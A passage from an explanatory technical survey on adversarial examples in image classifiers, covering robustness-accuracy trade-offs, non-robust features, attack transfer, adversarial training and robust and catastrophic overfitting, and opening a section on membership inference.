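3. The classifier can't distinguish these attacked examples from the ordinary ones in step 1, so it again follows the strong number in at most a share δ/0.05 of cases. Now, however, following the strong number would give the right answer.
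4. The classifier therefore gets at most 0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ of all examples right in this way. Counting the examples where the strong number is wrong doesn't raise the limit.

More training data can't help, because even the most accurate possible classifier for this data is vulnerable to attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has more than 99% accuracy on unmodified inputs and less than 1% under attack. With adversarial training, it has 95% accuracy on both.

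Their experiments distinguish this conflict from a shortage of data. With few MNIST images, adversarial training raised accuracy on clean test images, as a regulariser might. With more data, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy.

Accuracy and robustness may not conflict in the same way on real images, since their classes seem to be well separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, although it measured this separation only for the images in the datasets, not for all the images their sources could produce. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) describes some constructions in which the conflict persists with unlimited data and others in which it may come from having too few examples.

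The training objective may partly cause the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) argues that standard adversarial training is too strict because it pushes a model to keep all its class probabilities constant within the perturbation budget, when only the most likely class needs to stay the same. The paper's alternative objective reduced the trade-off but did not remove it when data were limited. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still treats when to expect a trade-off as an open question.

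Standard training may not find an accurate and robust classifier even if one exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes data that a classifier could separate perfectly even under attack. Standard training on this data still produces a fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

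Ilyas and colleagues propose that ordinary image datasets contain many patterns like the weak numbers. They define a feature as any function f(x) of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that it is correlated with the class. It is robustly useful if it stays correlated when the attacker chooses the worst change d within the budget:

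E[min over d of y · f(x + d)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. In the example with 1,000 numbers, each number has a correlation of about 0.1 with the class, and an attack of 0.2 reverses it to about −0.1.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea indirectly:

1. They trained an ordinary network on images with correct labels.
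2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the original class.
3. They changed the image slightly until the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They replaced the image's label with the target class. To a person, an image of a cat might now have the label "ship".
5. They trained a new network on these images and labels, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

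The table gives the new network's accuracy on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target classes set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. If the changes had exploited only accidents of the first network's fit, the new network would have learned nothing from them about unaltered images. The 43.7% from the fixed rule is stronger evidence than the 63.3% from random targets, because a little visible evidence of the target class might have ended up in the images when targets were random. Under the fixed rule, the visible content always indicates the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would score close to zero.

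Adversarial changes can therefore contain patterns that generally hold across the dataset. Learning these patterns is not overfitting in any of the usual senses, because they improve accuracy on test images. However, the experiment doesn't exclude other causes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such patterns and can't teach a new network to classify clean images.

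They also used an adversarially trained network to alter the training images, with the aim of keeping only robust features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Under an attack with a budget of 3/255, ordinary training on the altered images gave 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for the original images. At the more common budget of 8/255, accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, so changing the dataset gave much weaker protection than changing the training method. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had still learned non-robust features from the altered images.

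Other researchers question how meaningful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than strange artefacts of the dataset. Either way, patterns that help to classify new images differ from the noise that an overfitted model memorises.

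### Boundaries in many dimensions

Geometry helps explain why a model can seem stable in tests but still be easy to attack. Suppose an image with 3,072 values lies a distance a from a flat decision boundary. An attacker who knows the shortest direction to the boundary can reach it with a change of length a. A random change of length 5a typically moves the image only 5a/√3,072, or about 0.09a, towards or away from the boundary, so it almost never crosses.

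*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the chance of a random change crossing a flat boundary falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. It also extends the analysis to curved boundaries and more general data. These results don't require the classifier to have fitted any noise.

The researchers trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found attacks that fooled them on most test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images, up to five times as large as the successful attack. For 97% of the images, none of the changes fooled the network. With changes up to ten times as large, at least one succeeded on 41% of the images. With a flat decision boundary and the smallest possible attacks, that figure would be well under 0.01%, so the boundaries must curve or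 the attacks were larger than necessary. Adding random noise during training barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and greatly reduced their accuracy.

This account explains why random tests miss adversarial examples, but is less helpful in explaining why boundaries lie so close to the data. One reason may be that the data have far fewer dimensions than the input space, a gap that Haldar and colleagues study. They estimate that MNIST images, with 784 pixels, vary in only about 13 to 38 directions, and CIFAR-10 images in about 9 to 32. In their model, each cluster of inputs has a fixed offset in the unused directions, so the network learns to give those directions some weight. As the number of unused directions grows, the size of the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool the network falls towards zero. Haldar and colleagues infer that training on images with needlessly high resolution could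 make networks more vulnerable.

Limited data may still contribute to adversarial vulnerability. According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning one that is only accurate, and the number rises with the dimension of the data. A network can therefore have enough data for a small generalisation gap on clean images but too little to be robust. Xiong and colleagues also warn that most of this theory assumes simple synthetic data, such as Gaussian clusters.

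### Do attacks carry over between models?

If adversarial examples came only from chance patterns that one model learned from its training data, they should not fool a model trained on separate data. The 1,000-number example shows what to expect when a model has learned both real and chance patterns. Suppose two people each collect 100 examples and train a model by setting the weight for each number to the average, over their own examples, of that number multiplied by the class. The weights average 0.1, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker then changes every number by 0.2 to fool one of the two models.

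| Weights used to plan the attack | Accuracy of the attacked model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7% |
| The other model's weights | 21% |
| The attacked model's own weights | 0.1% |

The attack transfers because about 84% of the weights in each model have the correct sign. It becomes weaker because the remaining signs reflect noise in one set of 100 examples. If the numbers contained no information about the class, a transferred attack would have no effect on average.

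Transfer between real networks is also common but incomplete. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, ranks transfer as easiest between networks with the same architecture trained on different data, harder between architectures, and hardest between tasks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that overfitting can't readily explain why models trained on separate data often give the same wrong answer to an adversarial example. They tested a deep network and a linear classifier on attacks made for the deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time.

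Goodfellow and colleagues also combined twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. If an attack depended on features peculiar to one network, it should have mostly failed against the combined model. But an attack aimed at a single member gave the combined model an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for an attack aimed at all twelve.

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) tested whether attacks made on networks trained on one set of ImageNet classes also worked on networks trained on a different set. For three pairs of classes, the more effective of two attack methods caused errors on 48% to 61% of images. Success at producing a particular wrong answer depended on how similar the classes were. The other networks classified images as "large vehicle" 45% of the time when the images had been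 altered to look like "train" to the attacker's network, but only 6% of the time when they had been altered to look like "boat". Because these networks shared no classes, they can't have memorised the same examples, but they had evidently learned related patterns.

Other results show the limits of transfer. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), another survey, cites a large study where attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer did not transfer between architectures. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples occupy a region of about 25 dimensions around an input, and that two models share a significant part of it. They also constructed cases where transfer fails completely.

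Crawford and colleagues measured how many adversarial examples are quirks of one network by testing whether they transfer to others. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then ran the resulting images through four copies trained with different random seeds. In the table, an attack counts as a quirk if it changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes.

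| Budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Share of successful attacks that were quirks | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful attacks often exploit quirks, but almost all successful attacks at 8/255 exploit shared weaknesses. The quirks probably still exist at that budget, since gradient attacks seem to favour shared patterns when the budget is large enough to alter them. Most quirks were also unstable. Crawford and colleagues attacked images specifically to exploit quirks, then randomly flipped, cropped or otherwise adjusted the attacked images, and the network returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time.

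However, all the copies were trained on the same images. If the training set contained wrong labels, every copy could have fitted them and become vulnerable in the same places, and the measure would not count those weaknesses as quirks. Only transfer between models with separate training data can rule out this shared overfitting.

### Can overfitting make a model more robust?

Some researchers have claimed the opposite, that overfitting improves robustness at the cost of test accuracy. Their first experiments, in 2020, compared only the first and last epochs of training. Later experiments followed a small image network through 35 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images. In one set of runs, validation accuracy kept improving. In the other, a higher learning rate made the network overfit, with validation accuracy peaking after about five to ten epochs and then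 falling while training accuracy approached 100%.

The researchers attacked the version of the network with the best validation accuracy, then tested the same altered images on the versions saved at other epochs. They used FGSM and PGD with a maximum change of 0.3, and a third attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The third attack's success rate rose during training in the normal runs, but levelled off at about 50% to 60% in the overfitted runs. FGSM and PGD worked throughout training in both kinds of run.

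This design tests transfer between epochs more than robustness. In the normal runs, the best version was usually the last one, so later versions were increasingly similar to the one under attack. In the overfitted runs, the best version came early, and later versions had moved away from it. An image altered just enough to cross one version's decision boundary can easily fall on the correct side of another's. The success rates could therefore follow this pattern even if overfitting did not improve robustness. Measuring robustness would have required new attacks for every version.

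They also used indirect measures, which gave mixed results. On STL-10, an estimate of the smallest change that could fool the network rose from 0.4–1.0 to 1–5 in the overfitted runs. But the loss became several times more sensitive to changes in the input, which suggests greater vulnerability.

In theory, fitting the training set closely should protect a model from adversarial examples if the set is so dense that every possible adversarial example lies next to a correctly labelled training example. This would require far more data than image datasets contain.

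### Models with almost no generalisation gap

Some of the networks in Sutton and colleagues' experiments performed almost equally well on training and test images. The table gives the median over pairs of classes in Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), a set of German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10.

| | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.5% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
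| Test accuracy | 99.4% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Training images open to attack | 53.6% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| Test images open to attack | 53.0% | 77.0% | 90.0% |

The traffic-sign networks had no measurable generalisation gap, but attacks succeeded on 77% of test images. Training images were about as vulnerable as test images, so learning an image's correct label did not noticeably protect that image. The networks with the largest gap, on CIFAR-10, were also the most vulnerable, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute this to overfitting.

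Large vision-language models, which learn to connect images with text, would provide a stronger test. A model trained for only a few passes over billions of web images has little opportunity to memorise most of them. If overfitting were the main cause of adversarial examples, such a model should be much harder to fool. Under the linear and feature-based explanations, it would remain vulnerable, because neither depends on repeated examples or label noise.

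In their most relevant experiments, Sutton and colleagues attacked two standard ImageNet classifiers. The attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of the images, which shows that larger networks are vulnerable too. But the classifiers were only 71% and 67% accurate on unaltered images, and Sutton and colleagues did not measure training accuracy, so the results do not show that the vulnerability is independent of overfitting. A more direct experiment would train one copy of a vision-language model on fresh images and another on repeated images, for the same number of steps, and then attack both.

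## Why do models trained to resist attacks overfit?

Networks trained on attacked inputs overfit in a way that ordinary image networks seldom do. Past some point in training, their adversarial error keeps falling on training images but rises on test images, which is called robust overfitting. The most likely reason is that resisting attacks takes more data than the usual datasets contain. Once the network has learned the patterns that survive an attack, it lowers its training error further by memorising individual images. Researchers disagree about what causes this memorisation.

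### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over training examples of [max over z within ε of x of L(f_θ(z), y)].

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. Each training step tackles them in turn:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Hold the network fixed and attack each image, usually with several steps of PGD.
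3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient, discard the attacked images and start again with a new batch.

The third step treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the network would change the attack. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at that point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but in their experiments the worst-case loss fell consistently during training.

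A small linear model shows how such a step differs from an ordinary one. Its score is w·x, its weights are 2 and 1, and its loss for an example of class 1 is log(1 + e^(−score)). The training example is (0.5, 0.05), and the attacker can change each number by 0.1. The worst attack turns the example into (0.4, −0.05). With a learning rate of 1, one step gives:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
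| Before the step | 2 | 1 |
| After an ordinary step | 2.130 | 1.013 |
| After an adversarial step | 2.128 | 0.984 |

The second number weakly predicts the class, so ordinary training teaches the model to rely on it more. Adversarial training teaches the model to rely on it less, because the attack reverses the number's sign.

With a ten-step attack, the method needs ten extra gradient computations for each update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much work. A common variant called TRADES minimises the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions.

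### Why robust learning can need far more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that a model can need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. In their main data model, each example consists of d numbers whose averages have opposite signs in the two classes, with noise whose standard deviation is of order d^(1/4). A single training example is enough to bring the ordinary error below 1%. To reach the same error under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, a number of examples proportional to

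ε²√d

is enough for moderate ε, and no algorithm can manage with much less. Below about ε²√d/log d examples, ignoring constants, the expected adversarial error is close to 50%, which is what a model achieves by always naming the same class.

Suppose each example has a million numbers, each with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise of standard deviation 15. The attacker can change each number by 0.25. Training sets a linear model's weight for each number to the average, over the training examples, of that number times the class label (1 or −1).

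| Training examples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | under 0.1% | 67% | over 99.9% |

With one training example, each weight has a random error of about 15, much larger than its correct value of 1. The effects of these errors mostly cancel out on a new input because the input's noise is unrelated to them, but an attacker who knows the weights can make the effects add up. With twenty examples, the typical error falls to about 3.4, and the signal is then stronger than the attack.

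However, the lower bound holds even if the attacker doesn't know the weights. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, so the adversarial examples transfer between models.

How much extra data a model needs to resist attacks depends on the type of data. If every input number is 1 or −1, the model can round its inputs, which removes any attack smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this reduces the number of examples needed to the level of ordinary training. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a rounding layer there gave nearly the best robustness then known against attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.1.

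CIFAR-10 offers no such shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, even though its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%. The network had therefore overfitted in the sense that it had a large generalisation gap, almost all of it under attack. A shortage of data is a plausible cause, although the theorem covers only simple synthetic data. More and colleagues' bound for smooth regression models shows that noisy answers can also add to the gap. Neither result explains why further training would make a network worse.

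### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that models trained to resist attacks overfit on four image datasets. The table gives the lowest adversarial error on test images at any point in training, and the average over the last five epochs. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

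| Dataset | Lowest, ℓ∞ | Final, ℓ∞ | Lowest, ℓ2 | Final, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The ImageNet results come from continuing to train networks that other researchers had released. The final ℓ∞ error is uncertain because it swung widely over the last five epochs.

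On CIFAR-10, the adversarial error dipped just after epoch 100, when the training schedule cut the learning rate, and then climbed. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve but didn't stop the error from climbing, and the lowest error was higher than with the sudden cut.

The result from Rice and colleagues that most affected other researchers was that much of TRADES's apparent advantage over plain adversarial training came from early stopping. TRADES had a reported adversarial error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its best point and got 42.3% with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

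Choosing when to stop training by looking at the test set is a form of cheating, but it made little difference here. With 1,000 training images held out for validation, early stopping gave a ResNet-18 a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set.

They also checked whether double descent could explain the effect. Wider networks had lower adversarial error both at their best point and at the end of training, but the error rose between those two points in networks of every width. Longer training and larger size both raise a model's effective complexity, but here only longer training increased adversarial error.

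Robust overfitting is still easy to reproduce, but since 2020 researchers have begun to routinely compare a network's best version during training with its final one, so a new method can't look good merely because its developers stopped training before the network overfit. Researchers have also proposed several explanations for robust overfitting and found remedies that work better than early stopping.

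### Hard images that the network can only memorise

Lee and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the images that are hardest to classify. An attack makes every image harder to classify, but it affects those near the decision boundary most. In a logistic model, an image's effect on the weights during training is roughly proportional to 1 − σ(m), where m is its distance on the correct side of the boundary and σ is the logistic function. If an attack can reduce m by 1, this factor rises from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard image with m = 0.5, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy image with m = 5. Adversarial training therefore concentrates on the hard images, and does so more as the attack budget grows.

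Their experiments fit this account. They tracked accuracy on the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images, again judged by how often networks misclassified them. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100, accuracy on attacked versions of the hardest training images began to rise, and accuracy on attacked test images began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the easiest training images hardly changed. With ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly at that point.

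Timing alone can't establish a cause, so they also removed hard images from the training set after epoch 100. This raised test accuracy in both kinds of training, but more in adversarial training. Apparently, little of what the network had been learning from those images helped it with new ones. Sanyal and colleagues found that robustly trained networks leave some wrong labels unfitted, but training for long enough evidently overcomes much of their resistance to fitting them.

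In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) suggest why some images are hard. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and kept the most robust checkpoint of each network. They counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks of an architecture got wrong.

| Architecture | Images that every network got wrong |
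|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

The last two architectures are much larger than the first two. If the images were simply mislabelled, the count shouldn't fall so steeply as the architectures get larger. Lee and Chung conclude that each architecture can represent only some of the patterns that survive an attack, and that some images depend on patterns it can't represent.

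One analysis uses a simplified two-layer network. Most examples contain a pattern that the network can learn, but a few contain only random noise and a pattern that it can't learn. The loss on those few stays high, so they keep changing the weights. The network can only fit their noise, and eventually the weights that encode the noise overwhelm those that encode the learnable pattern.

They confirmed part of this with distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher network's class probabilities. The student overfitted less when the teacher was an adversarially trained network at its most robust point, and more when the teacher was the same network at the end of training. In the simplified model, a teacher that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on the unlearnable examples does not change the student's predictions on them, because a student that has learned nothing about those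 examples already predicts 0.5. A student with a confident teacher has to memorise noise, even if the teacher is robust.

If large networks have fewer unlearnable images, they might be expected to overfit less, but Rice and colleagues found a substantial rise in error at every width. Perhaps larger networks also memorise the remaining images more thoroughly.

### Labels that are wrong for attacked images

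Another possible cause is label noise. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that an attack creates such noise even when every original label is correct. Suppose 70% of people would see a cat in a blurry image and the rest would see a dog, and an attack makes the image slightly more dog-like. An accurate label for the attacked image might be 60% cat, but training still labels it 100% cat. The network can fit that label only by memorising the image.

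Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* and show that networks have ample capacity for such memorisation. They gave CIFAR-10 images completely random labels and trained a WRN-28-10 on attacked versions of the images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Under TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% training accuracy under attack. Plain adversarial training made no progress. Its gradients changed abruptly from step to step, because a small change in the weights can change the attack.

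Dong and colleagues got plain adversarial training to fit the random labels too by starting with the loss on clean images and gradually shifting to the loss on attacked ones. They found that weight decay, dropout and data augmentation did little to prevent this memorisation.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* also describes robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over epochs, so adversarial error should eventually fall again with more training. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rice and colleagues, whose runs may have ended too soon to reach a second descent. A developer would benefit from the second descent only if it brought the error below its first minimum, and early stopping takes much less compute than training long enough to find out.

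The main evidence for this explanation is that softer labels reduce robust overfitting. But the theory of hard images predicts the same thing, since softer labels also remove the need to memorise those images. Lee and colleagues propose softening each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. The distillation results suggest that softness alone isn't enough, because soft labels from an overfitted teacher make the overfitting worse. The benefit seems to depend on which images have soft labels.

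### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines the features a network loses as it overfits. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight classes in CIFAR-10, but not from each other.

Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes. A car's roof adds 2 to the score for "car", its wheels add 2 to the scores for both "car" and "truck", and all other scores are zero. The network then gives "car" a probability of 78%. Ignoring the wheels and doubling the weight on the roof would raise this to 86%, so that change lowers the training loss. But if an attack on a new image hides the roof, the first network still narrows the answer to two classes, while the second gives all ten classes the same probability.

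To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked test images. They then added up the similarities between classes, which gives a total between 0 and 90 for ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs, this total rose until epoch 108, when accuracy under attack peaked, and then fell sharply.

They repeated the experiment with different attack budgets in training. At 2/255, the best and final networks shared features to about the same extent, and robust overfitting was mild. The difference in feature sharing and the robust overfitting both grew as the budget rose to 8/255. Above 8/255, robust overfitting seemed to ease.

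| Training budget | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy under attack | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Final accuracy under attack | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| Shared-feature score at best point | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 |
| Shared-feature score at end | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Wei and colleagues argue that very strong attacks prevent the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to forget. However, the loss of accuracy shrinks largely because the networks' best accuracy is lower. As a share of best accuracy, the loss is about 11%, 12% and 10%.

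The pattern held for several datasets, for ℓ2 attacks and for a transformer. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that a large enough budget makes training discard shared features even though these features would help on attacked test data. But the measurements are correlations. A network might stop using shared features because it has begun to memorise individual images, in which case losing those features would be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause.

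### Sharp loss surfaces and a faulty objective

Some researchers attribute robust overfitting to the network settling in a sharp valley of the training loss. The loss on attacked test images differs slightly from the loss on attacked training images, so the test loss can be high at the bottom of a sharp training valley. To avoid such valleys, weight perturbation shifts the weights a little in a direction that raises the loss before each update, and computes the gradient there. Weight averaging uses the mean of the weights from many points in training, which tends to lie in a flatter region. Wei and colleagues list flattening the loss among the established remedies. Its success is only weak evidence that sharpness causes robust overfitting, because a method that keeps the valley flat may also make it harder to memorise single images.

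Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, goes further and argues that adversarial training should not be a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises exactly what the developer minimises. One reason is that the loss is only a stand-in for mistakes. Suppose an attacker can choose between two versions of an image in a problem with three classes:

| | Right class | Second class | Third class | Loss | Model's answer |
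|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Right |
| Version B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises the loss picks A, which doesn't fool the model, so the model never trains on B. It is reasonable for the developer to minimise the loss, because a low enough loss guarantees a correct answer, but maximising it can be the wrong goal for the attacker. This flaw would leave a network less robust than it appears in training, but it is present from the first epoch, so it doesn't on its own explain why adversarial error starts to rise halfway through.

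The memorisation of hard images has the most direct support of these explanations, because researchers have intervened on both the images and a teacher model's predictions for them. The noisy-label theory is largely compatible with it, since ambiguous images are likely to be hard.

### How much the remedies help

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with standard ways of reducing overfitting, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. For the last row, they added 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the training set.

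| Method | Lowest adversarial error | Final adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The error rose less with cutout and mixup than with the weight penalties, but its lowest value barely changed. Only the extra images lowered that value substantially, as one would expect if the underlying problem is a shortage of data. The error with extra images varied widely between epochs even late in training, so developers still had to pick a good version of the model.

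Soft labels have also produced clear gains. Wei and colleagues cite a method that raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. According to Lee and colleagues, the method combined distillation with weight averaging, so the figure doesn't show what either would achieve alone.

The best published accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was about 47% in 2018. Early stopping brought Rice and colleagues' networks to between 53% and 57%, and the extra images brought a ResNet-18 to about 60%. By 2024, the leading entries on the RobustBench leaderboard had passed 70% at a budget of 8/255. These were large networks trained on millions of synthetic images. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which is stronger than the PGD attacks used for the earlier figures. Wei and colleagues point out that training on synthetic data as a remedy requires far more images and computation.

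### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes much less compute if developers replace PGD with a single FGSM step, but this can cause a different failure called catastrophic overfitting. After some epoch, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops abruptly to almost zero, while the network continues to do well against the single-step attack used in training. In robust overfitting, by contrast, accuracy declines gradually and by a few points on most datasets. Catastrophic overfitting is to one method of attack, which is not one of the usual senses of "overfitting".

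This overfitting happens because a single-step attack relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction of the gradient. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.5, rises to 3.0 when the attack has moved each pixel by 3/255, and falls to 0.4 at 8/255. An FGSM attack moves each pixel by 8/255 in one step and produces an image with a lower loss than the original. PGD, moving in steps of 2/255, would find the peak in between.

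Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls such images abnormal adversarial examples and describes a feedback loop. At first the decision boundary is only slightly distorted, and few attacked images are abnormal. Training on the abnormal ones distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them. In one run with a budget of 16/255, the collapse came at the ninth epoch. Lin finds that suppressing these examples during training can prevent the collapse.

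Lin also calls the result a "pseudo-robust shortcut", meaning that some layers learn to defeat the single-step attack without becoming robust. Perturbing the weights by different amounts in different layers disrupts these shortcuts. Wei and colleagues' measure of shared features fell to 2.1 after a collapse, far below its level after ordinary robust overfitting. Lin argues that all forms of overfitting involve memorising particular training patterns too strongly, but this does not explain why only single-step training collapses so suddenly.

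*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews the other remedies. Some start the attack from a random point or add stronger noise, so that where the attack ends up is unpredictable. Others vary the step size, or start from the perturbation found for the same image in the previous epoch. Still others add a penalty that keeps the gradient similar at nearby inputs, which makes the single-step assumption closer to true.

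You and Lee's own method replaces the loss on the attacked image with an upper bound:

L(attacked) ≤ L(clean) + Δ·g + ¼‖Δ‖²,

where Δ is the change in the network's class scores under attack and g is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to those scores. For example, if an attack changes the scores for two classes from (2, 0) to (0, 0), the clean loss is 0.13 and the other terms are 0.24 and 1, for a total of 1.37. The actual loss on the attacked image is 0.69. The last term penalises any large change in the scores, whether or not it changes the answer. Because the bound is so pessimistic, one version of the method shifts gradually back to the ordinary loss during training.

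You and Lee report that their bound makes several existing single-step methods more robust, and that the resulting networks have smoother losses. However, the bound measures the change in scores only at the point where the single step lands, so it can't directly rule out a peak between the original image and that point. The error on single-step attacks can't reveal such a peak either. Developers who use single-step training therefore need to test the network regularly with a multi-step attack on held-out images and keep a version from before any collapse.

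## Why do overfitted models reveal their training data?

Overfitting here means that a model does better on its training records than on new ones, a difference called the generalisation gap. This gap is enough for membership inference, an attack in which someone guesses whether a record was in the training data. Even when the gap is close to zero, an attacker can still recognise a few unusual records.

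The harm depends on what membership reveals. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case in genetics. Researchers showed that summary statistics from genome studies could reveal whether a person with a known genome had taken part, and the US National Institutes of Health then removed such statistics from public websites.

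### The advantage of a simple attack

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, describe membership inference as a game:

1. A developer trains a model on records from some source.
2. A fair coin decides whether the attacker receives one of those records or a fresh record from the same source.
3. The attacker queries the model and guesses which kind of record it is.

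The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attacker calls members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of fresh records that the attacker wrongly calls members. The membership advantage is

advantage = TPR − FPR.

The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Because the coin is fair, the attacker is right with probability ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR), which equals ½ + ½ · advantage.

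The simplest attack on a classifier guesses "member" if the model's answer is right and "non-member" if it is wrong. Its TPR is then the model's training accuracy, and its FPR is the accuracy on fresh records. Therefore

advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy,

which is the generalisation gap. With 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, the advantage is 0.20. Given 100 members and 100 fresh records, the attacker recognises all 100 members but also mistakes 80 fresh records for members. That makes 120 correct guesses out of 200, or 60%.

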